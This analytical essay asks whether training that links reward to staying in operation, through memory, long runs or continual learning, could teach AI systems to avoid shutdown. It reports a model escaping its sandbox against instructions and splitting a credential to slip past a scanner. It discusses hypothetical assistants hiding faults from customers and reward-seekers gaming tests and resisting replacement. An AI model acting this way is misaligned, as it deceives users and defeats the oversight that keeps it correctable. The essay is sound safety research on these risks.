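Closed training has an advantage over deployment here because the system can be reset after a fatal event and face it again. The simulated walkers of Reda and colleagues could fall in one episode and start the next upright. A company could train CodeBot in the same way on thousands of simulated customers, some of whom cancel, and record zero reward after each cancellation. Cohen and colleagues list simulation among the established approaches to safe exploration, with self-driving as their example. The simulated cancellations would have to resemble real ones closely enough for the learned behaviour to carry over. The company would also have to keep the failed runs. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the examples from which an agent would learn to diagnose problems and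 recover. In this approach, learning after release contributes only new material for the simulation.

A language model also begins with knowledge that it did not get from reward. Its pretraining text contains many accounts of people switching machines off and replacing them, so it may predict that a cancelled assistant does no more work, much as AIXI can expect to die if it jumps off the cliff. This knowledge would lead a model to avoid shutdown only if the model also applied it to its own case and had some aim that a shutdown would frustrate. But prior knowledge can affect which behaviours a model produces, and so which ones the updates can strengthen.

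*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) shows how much this starting point can matter for medical models that first learn from example cases. When the training set contained no high-risk cases, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled run, so a later reward had no such choice to reinforce. When 30% of the high-risk cases remained, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled runs.

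Earlier experience can also partly replace repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues gave their agents data from a related environment before the single trial and steered them towards states that resembled the best ones in that data. They succeeded 20 to 60% more often than agents trained with existing methods. However, the earlier data helped agents recover from mistakes, and no mistake in these tasks was fatal.

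A deployed model already has the knowledge it gained in pretraining, even if its weights never change again. Updates after release could strengthen behaviour that draws on this knowledge, but only if a shutdown leaves some trace in the data used for those updates, such as a pause, a notice or a record of another copy being shut down.

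## Do persistent memory and long-running agents create the link?

A deployed system with frozen weights can still keep a record of a shutdown, because text written in one session remains after it ends. Suppose a customer cancels a copy of CodeBot and the service logs the reason. A copy started the next morning can read that log. The lone CodeBot with nightly updates had no such record, since its hundredth update never ran. But rewards don't update a frozen model, so any link between survival and reward has to act through what the system writes, what it or its operators keep, and what a later session reads.

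### Where a system can keep what it learns

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts agent memory by where it is stored. Contextual memory is the text the model can read during a session, and it normally disappears when the session ends. External memory is a store outside the model, such as a file of notes or a database, and the system fetches entries from it as needed. Activation memory consists of saved internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Parametric memory is any set of weights that keeps changing after release. It includes adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers attach to a large model without changing its original weights.

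An external store can hold records of events, general facts or skills. For CodeBot, an event might be a customer's complaint on Tuesday, a fact might be that the customer works in Python, and a skill might be short instructions for repairing sorting errors.

These forms differ in how much they can change a system and in whether people can read the change. An instruction of a few hundred characters has a limited effect on a frozen model, and a reviewer can read all of it. Months of weight updates can take a model far from the version its developers tested, and people can't read the changes directly. Other forms fall in between. Saved internal states may have a fixed size, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes them as difficult to inspect, edit or move to another model. A text store that grows without limit stays readable in principle, but may become too long for anyone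 to review.

An adapter that learns from reward after release is a small weight update, so its effect on survival depends on its credit span, as with any other weights. Text memory needs separate treatment because reward never updates it directly.

### How a note changes behaviour

*VLRLA* (2026) gives an example of past feedback changing a model's behaviour through its input. A robot is told to put a small power supply on a plate, but not whether to use the green plate or the yellow one. It scores 1 for the right plate and 0 for anything else, and each score becomes part of the model's input on later attempts. Averaged over 44 runs, the success rate rose steadily after the first attempt, once the model's input included a score.

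The score in this experiment gives the model information but doesn't change its weights. The model uses the score because of its earlier training. A note about a cancellation would work the same way. If CodeBot reads that a customer left after it reported a fault, it can infer that reporting faults leads to cancellations. It may still go on reporting faults if its earlier training gave it no tendency to avoid cancellations. If it already has that tendency, it can learn from the note how to act on it.

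Notes can also come to favour keeping the system running, even when the model has no such tendency, if some process selects among them. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection process for code repair. One frozen model, the actor, repairs faulty programs using a skill, which is an instruction of exactly 360 characters. A second frozen model, the editor, uses the failed repairs to propose a new version of the skill. A gate then runs both versions on fresh tasks and keeps the new one only if it does better on private tests for that kind of task and passes checks for losses on earlier kinds.

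Over 27 streams of tasks, the agent accumulated 63 skills and scored an average of 0.055 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an agent that never changed its instructions. It would lose that gain if its skills were erased. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends a similar comparison for measuring memory, between an agent with its accumulated memory and a matched agent whose memory has been reset. The gap between the two also measures how much performance an agent loses when its memory is wiped.

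Cheng and colleagues' gate checks only whether programs work. A company could instead keep whichever instruction leads fewer customers to cancel. At the cancellation rates assumed earlier, it would keep "repair faults without mentioning them" and discard "report faults at once". CodeBot would then act in a way that keeps it in service, even though its weights had not changed.

A skill can also affect tasks that weren't used to select it. When Cheng and colleagues applied skills that had passed the gate to every kind of task, the average score was 0.713, below the 0.775 of the agent that never updated. When they restricted each skill to its own kind of task, the score was 0.816. An instruction that a company kept because it suited one impatient customer could similarly change how CodeBot deals with all the others.

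*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) selects the software that manages an agent's memory. A language model writes candidate designs as computer code. Each design first gathers experience on one set of tasks, where success does not count, and is then scored on its success on another set. The search builds mostly on designs that scored well, and it produced 43 designs in 11 steps. The best of them beat four hand-made memory systems in all four test domains, which included household tasks described in text and dungeon games. The models stayed fixed throughout, but a design's score on the later tasks depended on what the system had stored during the earlier ones.

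### Training that spans several sessions

Before release, a developer can also train the weights on the combined reward from several sessions. Notes that a system writes in one session can then earn reward in a later session, and losing them reduces reward.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model up to three attempts at each task, such as a puzzle or a simulated shopping trip. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection, and on the next attempt it could read its earlier actions and reflections. Training credited each action with the reward from its own attempt plus the rewards from later attempts, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. It also scored each reflection on the result of the next attempt. After training, with its weights frozen, the model's success rate in three test environments was 11 to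 19 percentage points higher than that of models trained on single attempts.

A calculation shows what a wipe would cost under this rule. Suppose success is worth 1, and one agent goes straight for the solution with a 30% chance of success each time. Its expected return is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 0.6² × 0.3 ≈ 0.48

Another agent spends the first attempt exploring, with no chance of success, and its notes then raise its chance to 70% per attempt. Its expected return is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6² × 0.7, or about 0.50, so training slightly favours exploring. Erasing the notes after the first attempt would not affect the agent that never relied on them, but it would lower the exploring agent's chance to 30% per attempt and cut its expected return by almost half, to 0.26.

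The scoring gives neither agent a reason to prolong its work. Jiang and colleagues end a trial at the first success, which is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. *MAGE* (2026) also adds up reward across attempts, but it rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before, so another attempt at the same level adds nothing to the return. Training across sessions makes memory valuable, but whether further sessions are also valuable depends on the scoring.

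Training a model to manage a lasting store can extend credit over many more sessions. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to go through a long conversation session by session, adding, changing or deleting entries in the store. After the last session, a separate model that stays fixed during training uses the store to answer questions. The trained model's score for each session depends on how well the final store answers the questions whose evidence came from that session. Training starts with conversations of up to 8 sessions, then moves to 16 and 32. The score for the first session can therefore depend on whether an entry made then is still in the store, in usable form, 31 sessions later.

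A long span makes it hard to tell which action deserves the credit. If an answer is wrong, the model may have stored the fact badly or overwritten it twenty sessions later. Yan and colleagues also point out that comparing scores is unfair once runs have edited their stores differently, because they no longer face the same task. They therefore add a local score, running the next session several times from the same saved store and comparing the results as soon as it ends. This score spans one session, while the global score spans the whole conversation. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode is up to 32 sessions long, although a single session looks like the episode.

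Other methods assign credit differently. *Learning to Remember* (2026) rewards every session in which the model writes to memory with the average result of the question sessions in the same run, so a useless entry is rewarded along with the useful ones. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) tries to credit results to the particular entries that produced them. *MemQ* (2026) passes credit for a later success back through the chain of memories that helped create one another, and weights it by the number of links instead of elapsed time. An old memory can therefore get as much credit as a recent one that is the same number of links from the success. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) lists several more methods that use later results to assign credit to earlier decisions about what to store.

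In training of this kind, losing memory does reduce reward. If someone erased the memory store used by Yan and colleagues after session 16, the final store would contain almost nothing about the first 16 sessions, and questions about them would score around zero. The trained model can also keep what it learned when it is deployed with frozen weights, as the assistant trained on quarterly profit would have done.

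However, the updates can strengthen only a narrower range of behaviour. During this training, only the model deletes entries from the store. The conversations come from a fixed benchmark, so nothing the model writes changes how many sessions follow. The model can learn which entries to keep, but it cannot learn to protect the store from other people, because its actions never affect that risk in any run. The scoring also discourages hoarding. Yan and colleagues subtract a penalty once the store exceeds a set share of the conversation's length, and *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* penalises growth as well.

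Real use could supply the missing cases, because some users clear an assistant's notes after a bad or intrusive answer. If a company trained on records of this, with reward that spanned the sessions before and after the wipe, the updates would favour answers that do not lead users to clear the notes. A model could avoid wipes by giving better answers or by concealing how much it had stored.

### Runs that end before the task does

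A long task links reward to continued operation within a single run. An agent that works for hours may crash, run out of time, be stopped by its user, or fill its context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. In *MAGE*, all the reward for a task arrives at the last step of the attempt, so a run that stops earlier earns nothing. Pu and colleagues scored a crashed or timed-out run below one with a wrong answer. Under either rule, the cut-off counts as a termination with a low score.

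Comparing runs of the same task then favours agents that keep going. Suppose a developer starts 100 runs and each finds its route blocked. Fifty stop and report the obstacle. The other fifty look for a way round it, and five of these finish the task. The five score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages, calculated as for the thousand copies of CodeBot, are:

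| What the run did | Runs | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped and reported | 50 | −0.23 | −11.5 |
| Kept going and failed | 45 | −0.23 | −10.3 |
| Kept going and finished | 5 | +4.36 | +21.8 |

Nine in ten of the runs that kept going failed, but the update still favours keeping going, with a total advantage of +11.5, because stopping never earned any reward. The update would favour stopping only if the developer gave a reward of more than 0.1 for a clear report of the obstacle, since the runs that kept going earned 0.1 on average.

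None of this needs learning in deployment, because the released model keeps the habit after the developer freezes its weights.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes behaviour that fits this pattern. It concerns an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, the closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

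In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program ran.

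In both cases the model persisted with a task, which is different from trying to stay in operation. In a third incident, the model's commands kept hanging, and it issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, though the command timed out before it took effect. A system protecting its own running processes would hardly have chosen that command. OpenAI describes the behaviour and the new safeguards but doesn't explain how training had scored unfinished runs. The comparison of runs is therefore a possible but unproven cause of the persistence.

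One of the safeguards is a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened. If a developer trained a model with such a monitor and scored paused runs as failures, the updates would favour whatever avoids a pause, including methods the monitor fails to recognise. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, which it addressed with further training. Without that training, after many hours of work, a model could forget an instruction to stop at a certain point.

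If an agent cannot extend a ten-hour time limit or enlarge its context window, training favours finishing sooner and wasting less of the window.

An avoidable risk of interruption reduces an agent's expected reward more on longer tasks. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that someone stops the run for good, and all the reward arrives at the end. About 90% of runs finish a ten-hour task, but only about 18% finish a task that takes a full week. Removing the risk would raise expected reward by about 10% of the full reward in the first case and 82% in the second. An agent that saves its progress loses much less if a new session can continue from its notes, because an interruption then loses only the work since the last save. The larger loss would come from losing the notes.

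These pressures extend only over the length of a training run. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers won't do reinforcement learning on runs that last a year, and may do it on runs of "a week or a month at most". When OpenAI writes of work that can last for weeks, it means the model in use, and the training runs may be shorter. A model can also keep going for much longer than its training runs, as the simulated Hopper did. A week-long training run could include a user's decision to stop that run, but it would rarely include the developer's decision to retire the model.

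### What stops and what carries on

Memory and long tasks make it more important to say which part of a system survives. The table shows how common events in an agent's operation affect four candidates: a running process, a set of weights, a store of memory and a model line.

| Event | What stops | What carries on | What it costs in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session ends | The process | Weights, notes, model line | The score for the task, if it is unfinished and nobody resumes it |
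| A new model takes over the old notes | The old weights' work | Notes, model line | Whatever the new model does worse, plus all reward to the old weights |
| One copy stops while others run | That copy's process | Weights, shared notes, model line | That copy's unfinished work |
| Someone erases the notes | The store | Process, weights, model line | The later successes that depended on them |

How much is lost when a model is replaced depends on the form of the memory. A new model can read old notes in plain text, but saved internal states work only with the model that produced them, and an adapter works only with the weights it was trained on. A company that keeps CodeBot's experience as text can therefore replace the model and lose little of what CodeBot learned from its customers, but the new model could not use experience stored in an adapter.

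Xiong and colleagues tested something close to replacing one model with another. They searched for memory designs with one model doing the tasks, then tried the best designs with a more capable model, and report that these designs consistently did better than the hand-made systems. The test covers only the method of keeping notes, and a model that inherits another model's actual notes might do worse with them.

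If an agent with frozen weights learns only through text, and each new model reads the same text, then losing the stored text harms performance much more than ending a session or replacing the model. A selection process that keeps useful notes would favour notes that help any model that reads them do well, and would not favour preserving a particular model.

### Long tasks and persistent operation

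*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) distinguishes long tasks from persistent operation. An agent on a long task may work for days towards one assigned goal, and it stops when the task ends. In persistent operation, the agent carries state from one task to the next, so earlier tasks influence what it does later. An agent that answers short requests for a year and keeps notes on them can therefore be closer to persistent operation than one that spends a week on a single proof.

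Notes alone would not make the change Shkolnikov proposes. Most agents with memory still get each goal, and the rules for retrying and stopping, from the software around the model, called the harness. The proposal would move part of this control into a separate component, the artificial id, which influences whether the agent continues, drops or changes what it is doing. A general language model, the "ego", would work out how to act on that influence. The names come from Freud, but Shkolnikov uses them only to separate drive from reasoning. The id would keep adapting after release, and its state would persist from one task to the next.

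The supporting experiment uses a simulated organism in a dish. A controller with twenty adjustable numbers steers the organism's body for a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When the controller expires, a slightly changed copy of a controller that is still alive takes over the same body. No controller receives a reward, a goal or any information about its remaining lifetime. Controllers that keep the body near food last longer and so have more chances to be copied.

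Under these conditions, useful steering developed. In a world where the organism had to sense moving food, the populations spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near it in three runs. The best constant push without sensing reached 40.5%, and a hand-built controller reached 67.4%. Shkolnikov then swapped the left and right signals from the food sensor. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1%, while those that kept adapting recovered to more than 40.5% in all three runs. In an earlier and simpler world, selection had unexpectedly produced a steady backward push that held the body just inside the feeding zone without using the sensors.

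Unlike the four-premise argument, this mechanism does not use reward. Selection in the dish directly favours controllers that last longer, so there is no credit span for an engineer to shorten. Shkolnikov acknowledges that survival still measures fitness for the population, even though no individual controller receives it as a signal. Staying near food counts as a learned tendency to survive in the sense that selection has made life-prolonging behaviour more common, which does not require any controller to represent its own survival.

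The experiment is a long way from a working agent, with one kind of body and three independent runs, and it doesn't test whether a drive carries over from one task to another. Shkolnikov claims no evidence of self-preservation by an individual controller, and nobody has yet coupled such a drive to a language model. The proposal leaves open how a deployed id would learn. An id that adapted to the results of its tasks might be under little pressure to last. But the id is also meant to keep the system in a "sustaining region", the range of conditions that support its continued operation. An id that did this well would promote the system's survival however it was trained.

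Shkolnikov lists shutdown among the risks that the experiment did not test. If a persistent agent could copy itself or pass on its adapted state, stopping one instance would no longer stop the process. Shkolnikov recommends keeping permissions, credentials and the ability to replicate outside the part that adapts, so that an agent that develops a drive to continue cannot give itself the means to do so.

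## What would training under such a link lead a system to want?

The controllers in Shkolnikov's dish came to stay near food without any aim of living longer. Reward could have a similar effect on a deployed model. Under premise 4, the updates strengthen behaviour that keeps the system on, whatever the reason for that behaviour. The reason starts to matter when the system meets a situation that was not in its training.

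In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) define a system as having a motivation for something if it favours actions that it predicts will bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings. In this sense, a chess program that searches for winning moves wants to win.

### Four reasons to hide a fault

The assistant scored on quarterly profit learned to hide faults because customers who heard about them cancelled more often. If the company now catches it hiding one, there are several possible explanations. The assistant may have a habit of repairing its mistakes without mentioning them, without predicting whether the customer would cancel. It may want reward and expect none from a customer who has left. It may want to finish the customer's program, which it can't do once the customer has switched it off. Or it may want to stay in service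 as an end in itself, even when that brings no reward and doesn't help the work.

All four earn the same reward in training, so the updates do not choose between them. New situations could tell them apart:

| Situation | Habit | Wants reward | Wants to finish the work | Wants to stay in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer will now cancel over slow replies | Carries on as before | Speeds up | Speeds up | Speeds up |
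| The company offers the whole quarter's reward today if the assistant then shuts down | Carries on as before | Accepts | Refuses until the program is finished | Refuses |
| Another assistant is ready to finish the program equally well | Carries on as before | Resists replacement | Accepts replacement | Resists replacement |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a practical test similar to the offer in the second row, called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its present reward should do so, even if it knows that the developers will then decide not to release it. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training a model to decline may only teach it to distrust such offers. A model that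 wants to stay in service has a reason to decline even without that training. It also has a reason to accept a successor politely if resisting would expose it.

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a collection of habits would be enough if training used only a few kinds of scoring, since one habit for each could earn full reward. But if the system keeps meeting situations for which it has no habit, and can still work out what would score well, the updates strengthen the general motive that led it to work this out. A model that learns from thousands of customers meets far more such situations than one trained on a fixed set of exercises, so learning in deployment may favour general motives over habits.

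Training could also turn survival from a means into an end. A system that seeks to stay in service in order to finish its work has to reason that staying in service helps it finish. Redwood Research suggests that if this reasoning never changes what the system does in training, it may disappear, leaving a system that seeks to stay in service for no further reason. Redwood calls such a system an influence-seeker and expects it to give up present reward when that helps it stay in service. Nobody has shown a system changing in this way.

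### Does reward become the goal?

The idea that the assistant hides faults to earn reward assumes that training by reward makes a system want reward. Turner (2022) disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

His main example is a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and grasping it. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training, but thoughts about the button have not driven its past actions. If it wants the trash put away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button would train it to do so again and neglect the trash.

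Turner argues that selecting agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

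The same reply weakens the step from "training rewarded staying in service" to "the system wants to stay in service". For the profit-scored assistant, hiding faults, keeping customers and earning profit went together, so training could have taught it to want any of them. But Turner's view still allows other motives for survival. A robot that wants trash put away has the same incentive to avoid shutdown as the coffee-fetching robot. Turner also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who says an AI would probably want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. On this view, a system is more likely to protect itself for the sake of its task than for reward.

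Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, and he expects agents to acquire some weaker interest in reward. He has since dropped one supporting argument, that an agent would form its main goals before it knew anything about reward. A language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so the updates can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce a reward optimizer.

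*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion, contains a counterexample from the writer gwern. A network chooses repeatedly between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left if someone freezes its weights and swaps the levers. A second network, trained by the same rule, receives a record of its past rewards. After the swap, it fails perhaps five times, then switches to the right lever, even though its weights are also frozen. So a training rule that does no planning has produced a network that follows reward. A frozen language model that reads its past scores in its notes is more like the second network.

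The lever task cannot show that a system would choose reward over a task, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task. Another contributor to the discussion argues that agents that choose actions by predicting future reward will pursue reward more strictly as their predictions improve. This argument applies to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead for moves with a high predicted score. It applies to a language model only if training has produced a similar process inside it.

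*Two notions of a goal* takes a middle position, separating the states an agent pursues, such as eating an ice cream, from the measure by which it learns which states are worth pursuing, such as the brain's reward signal. A frozen agent only pursues the states it has already learned to pursue, while a continual learner revises them at the same time. It must therefore weigh the states it now pursues against the chance of finding something better, and reward supplies the common measure. If this is right, reward plays a larger part in guiding a continual learner than a frozen one. But the argument has a gap for language models, which can explore by sampling different answers. The learning rule, outside the model, compares the answers' scores afterwards, so the model need not make the comparison itself.

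Researchers also add pressure by keeping the training methods that earn the most reward. In a reply to *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, Turner wrote that this pressure was probably too weak to produce systems that care about reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that graders, the programs that score a model's answers, reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, wants the opposite. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. The difference between how often the two copies use the style measures how far the model favors what the grader rewards over what the other authority wants. If, for example, the first copy uses the style 80%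 of the time and the second 30%, the difference is 50 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The late version's decision to keep or break its promise depended far more on what it believed graders reward than the early version's did. The measure also rose from 33 to 86 points in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its scoring.

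The experiment does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. It also provides no direct evidence about shutdown. But the models changed their behaviour because of what they had read, without any reward for the change. Such a model might therefore start avoiding cancellations as soon as it believed its graders counted them against it, even if no cancellation had ever lowered its score.

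### Reward now and reward later

A system that wants reward might want it only within the current episode (an on-episode reward-seeker) or in later episodes as well (a beyond-episode reward-seeker). Only the second kind would lose reward it wants by being withdrawn.

If the assistant that learns every night from customers' ratings of single conversations is an on-episode reward-seeker, it gains a point by reporting a fault, and a cancellation the next day does not reduce the reward it seeks. It also has no reason to hide bad behaviour from developers in order to be released. When asked to check another copy's work, it would probably report misconduct if reports earn reward, since it does not care about the other copy's future. A beyond-episode reward-seeker may value the later rewards of every copy that shares its weights. It would lose all of those rewards if the company withdrew the model,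 so it has a reason to hide the fault and pass the company's tests.

An on-episode reward-seeker still resists a shutdown that falls inside its episode. The profit-scored assistant's episode lasts until the end of the quarter, so a cancellation in the first week takes away most of its reward. Redwood Research warns that a system that sees its whole deployment as one episode could even come to see taking power from people as a workable way to secure its reward.

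One researcher argued in 2026 that learning in deployment may discourage a system from wanting reward beyond the current episode, even though deployment offers a long future to care about. When training episodes are isolated, wanting later reward barely reduces the reward a system earns, because it can do little about later episodes. In deployment, episodes affect one another, and a system that acts on this desire gives up some reward to do so.

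Suppose two copies of CodeBot work on the same program, and the company scores each on its own part because that gives clearer feedback. If the first copy spends time fixing the second copy's code, its own score falls from 1 to 0.8 and the second copy's rises from 0.5 to 1. Their total score rises by 0.3, but the update to the first copy's choice reflects only its loss of 0.2. The extra 0.5 cancels out of the second copy's updates, as the benefit of past cooperation did for the simplest agents in the prisoner's dilemma tests.

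Confession training could have a similar effect. Developers score a model separately on how honestly it reports what it did in an earlier episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker that had found a way to cheat might conceal it so that the developers wouldn't remove it, and would then lose the reward for confessing honestly. In the fault example, it would lose a rating point every time it hid a fault to keep a customer, and the nightly updates would train against the habit.

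The argument depends on the company scoring short stretches of work. If it scored the whole program or the whole quarter, helping the other copy and keeping the customer would both earn reward. Learning in deployment therefore discourages long-range reward-seeking only when the scored period ends before the benefit arrives.

A capable system could also keep its goal despite this pressure by behaving like an on-episode reward-seeker while updates could still change it, in order to collect more reward later. It would need to understand its own training and have some skill in planning around it. The same researcher doubts that models in the near future will do this well, and notes that the two kinds of reward-seeker are so alike that a small change to the weights might turn one into the other.

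A system could also easily drift toward wanting later reward. A slight interest in later reward hardly changes what the system does within an episode, so training updates may not remove it, and notes from earlier sessions could strengthen it after release. What the system wants also depends on what it identifies with. Text about AI usually refers to a model by one name, as though all its copies were a single thing, and developers train models to have a stable character, so a model might treat reward to any copy as its own from the start. However, Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it sometimes identifies with that one conversation.

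Developers' choices may also favour beyond-episode reward-seekers, because a system that cares about deployment has a reason to look good in tests that one caring only about the current episode lacks. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep finding reward-seekers and training away the visible signs, they may end up with influence-seekers, which are harder to detect because they want above all to stay in service. The developers would then have selected for that desire without ever rewarding survival.

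Weighing these considerations, the researcher gave a 55% chance to on-episode reward-seekers, 25% to beyond-episode ones that guard their goal and 20% to beyond-episode ones that do not. These figures are one person's tentative judgement about near-future models. They assume that the model is one of these kinds of reward-seeker, so they don't estimate how likely reward-seeking is.

### Where longer aims could come from

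A system may also have an aim other than reward that extends beyond the end of its episode. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways training could produce such an aim.

One possibility is that a longer-term aim arises by itself. Goals do not automatically come with time limits, and a model that has learned to solve maths problems in five-minute episodes may still care whether somebody solves a problem after its episode ends. A model may also adopt a longer-term aim when it tries to make sense of a confused set of impulses. Training updates penalise such an aim only when it reduces reward within the episode, for example if the model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century.

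Developers can try to train away a model's long-term aims. For example, they can offer a model that wants gold coins over all time a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it not to choose the later coins. Deployment in which episodes affect one another might create such choices without anyone designing them. Carlsmith cautions that the method works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, the model may take the coins now so that training doesn't change its long-term aim.

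The other way is for training to create the long-term aim because it makes the model try harder to score well. A model that is curious only about the near term might score higher if its curiosity extended into the far future, since it would then have a reason to please its trainers and avoid being changed. Carlsmith doubts that small updates could easily produce this change, because each must improve the score by itself. He compares it to making small adjustments to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family until he is devoted to the distant future. But he does not rule it out, because training in very many dimensions often finds paths that people did not expect.

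Neither way requires survival to have earned reward. Longer episodes may make such aims more likely. Carlsmith suspects that a model trained on month-long episodes would think more about distant consequences and predict them better, and so would more easily acquire an aim that extends beyond the episode.

A company may also create such an aim on purpose through short episodes, by rewarding actions that seem likely to raise its long-term profit. Carlsmith worries that the people judging the actions can't see the actual results, so they may be unable to tell a model that wants the company to prosper honestly from one that wants it to prosper at other people's expense. They might also fail to notice a model that includes its own continued service in every plan. Carlsmith concludes that training for long-term goals, through long or short episodes, makes aims of this kind more likely.

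### How values can change after release

Continual learning adds ways for a system's aims to appear or change after the developer has finished testing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) identifies three.

The first is training on data that nobody selected with good values in mind. Before release, a developer can remove exercises that reward bad conduct and add ones that teach good conduct. After release, the model learns from whatever work it gets, and it may come to resemble an agent that does well at that work. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulation. Researchers have already trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI wrote it. The profit-scored assistant is another example, but an assistant rewarded for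 each sale could learn manipulation even if it got no reward for lasting longer.

Keeping the learning in short written notes would limit such changes. The developer could also mix a little character training into every update, or quickly correct a model that behaves badly in a new situation, which is not possible with a frozen model.

Reflection may also change a system's values. A model whose aims of being helpful, harmless and honest conflict may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others, and developers may encourage it to think through its values. A continual learner can store its conclusions in notes or weights, where they affect every later session. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that such reflection will simplify values into broader principles, for better or worse, though it notes that other researchers disagree.

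Reflection could make a system's aims longer-term. Redwood Research argues that a system that wants immediate reward has little reason to preserve that desire, so even a small long-term desire alongside it may win out. It also doubts that a concept like "reward on this episode" would give much guidance to a system that could control its own training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out this process of reflection. Carlsmith is less sure where reflection leads, since some people who reflect on their values come to care about the distant future, others still choose short-term goals, and some do their work well without much reflection.

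Values can also spread between copies through shared memory. Copies of a coding assistant working on one project may already read the same instruction file, so a conclusion that one copy writes there can influence the others. A copy that wants to influence the future has a reason to write such entries, unlike one that only wants to finish its current task, so its aims may spread further even if they begin rarely. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that an ambitious aim might need to arise in only one copy to reach others through memory or online learning. If the shared notes contain the system's entire learned character, a copy could also use them to start new agents without having access to the weights.

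The routes to a wish for survival differ in whether they need survival to earn reward:

| Route | Does survival have to earn reward? |
|---|---|
| A habit that happens to prevent shutdown | Yes, unless selection among versions or notes favours it |
| Wanting reward on the current episode | Yes, and the shutdown must fall inside the episode |
| Wanting reward on later episodes | Not during past training, but the system must expect more reward if it stays |
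| A long-term aim for its work | No |
| Developers keeping the models that hide their faults | No |
| Training data that nobody curated | Only if the data reward lasting longer |
| Reflection with stored conclusions | No |
| Spread through shared memory | No |

Several routes can act on the same system. An assistant might acquire a long-term aim for its customer's program through reflection, with no reward for survival, and have little idea which of its actions lead customers to cancel. Training on quarterly profit would teach it which ones do. The link between survival and reward would then teach the assistant how to avoid shutdown when it already had a motive to do so.

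## Has the link been observed in any trained system?

A system can come to avoid shutdown without the link. To show that the link is the cause, an experiment has to compare systems that differ only in whether their training updates use reward from after a possible shutdown.

Researchers could test whether the link produces a learned tendency to avoid shutdown by training two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of updates. Between tasks, someone may shut a copy down permanently, and the copy's behaviour affects how likely this is. Each action's score counts only reward from the current task for the closed copy, but also includes reward from later tasks for the linked copy, with a zero for every task lost to a shutdown. The researchers then freeze both copies and put them in new situations where they might be shut down. If the linked copy gives up more reward to avoid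 shutdown, and the difference persists when the researchers repeat the training, the link has produced a learned tendency.

Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. The researchers could shut down a linked copy at random, regardless of what it does, and that copy should not learn to avoid shutdown. They could also repeat the whole comparison on live users after release, to test whether learning in deployment adds to the effect of a long credit span.

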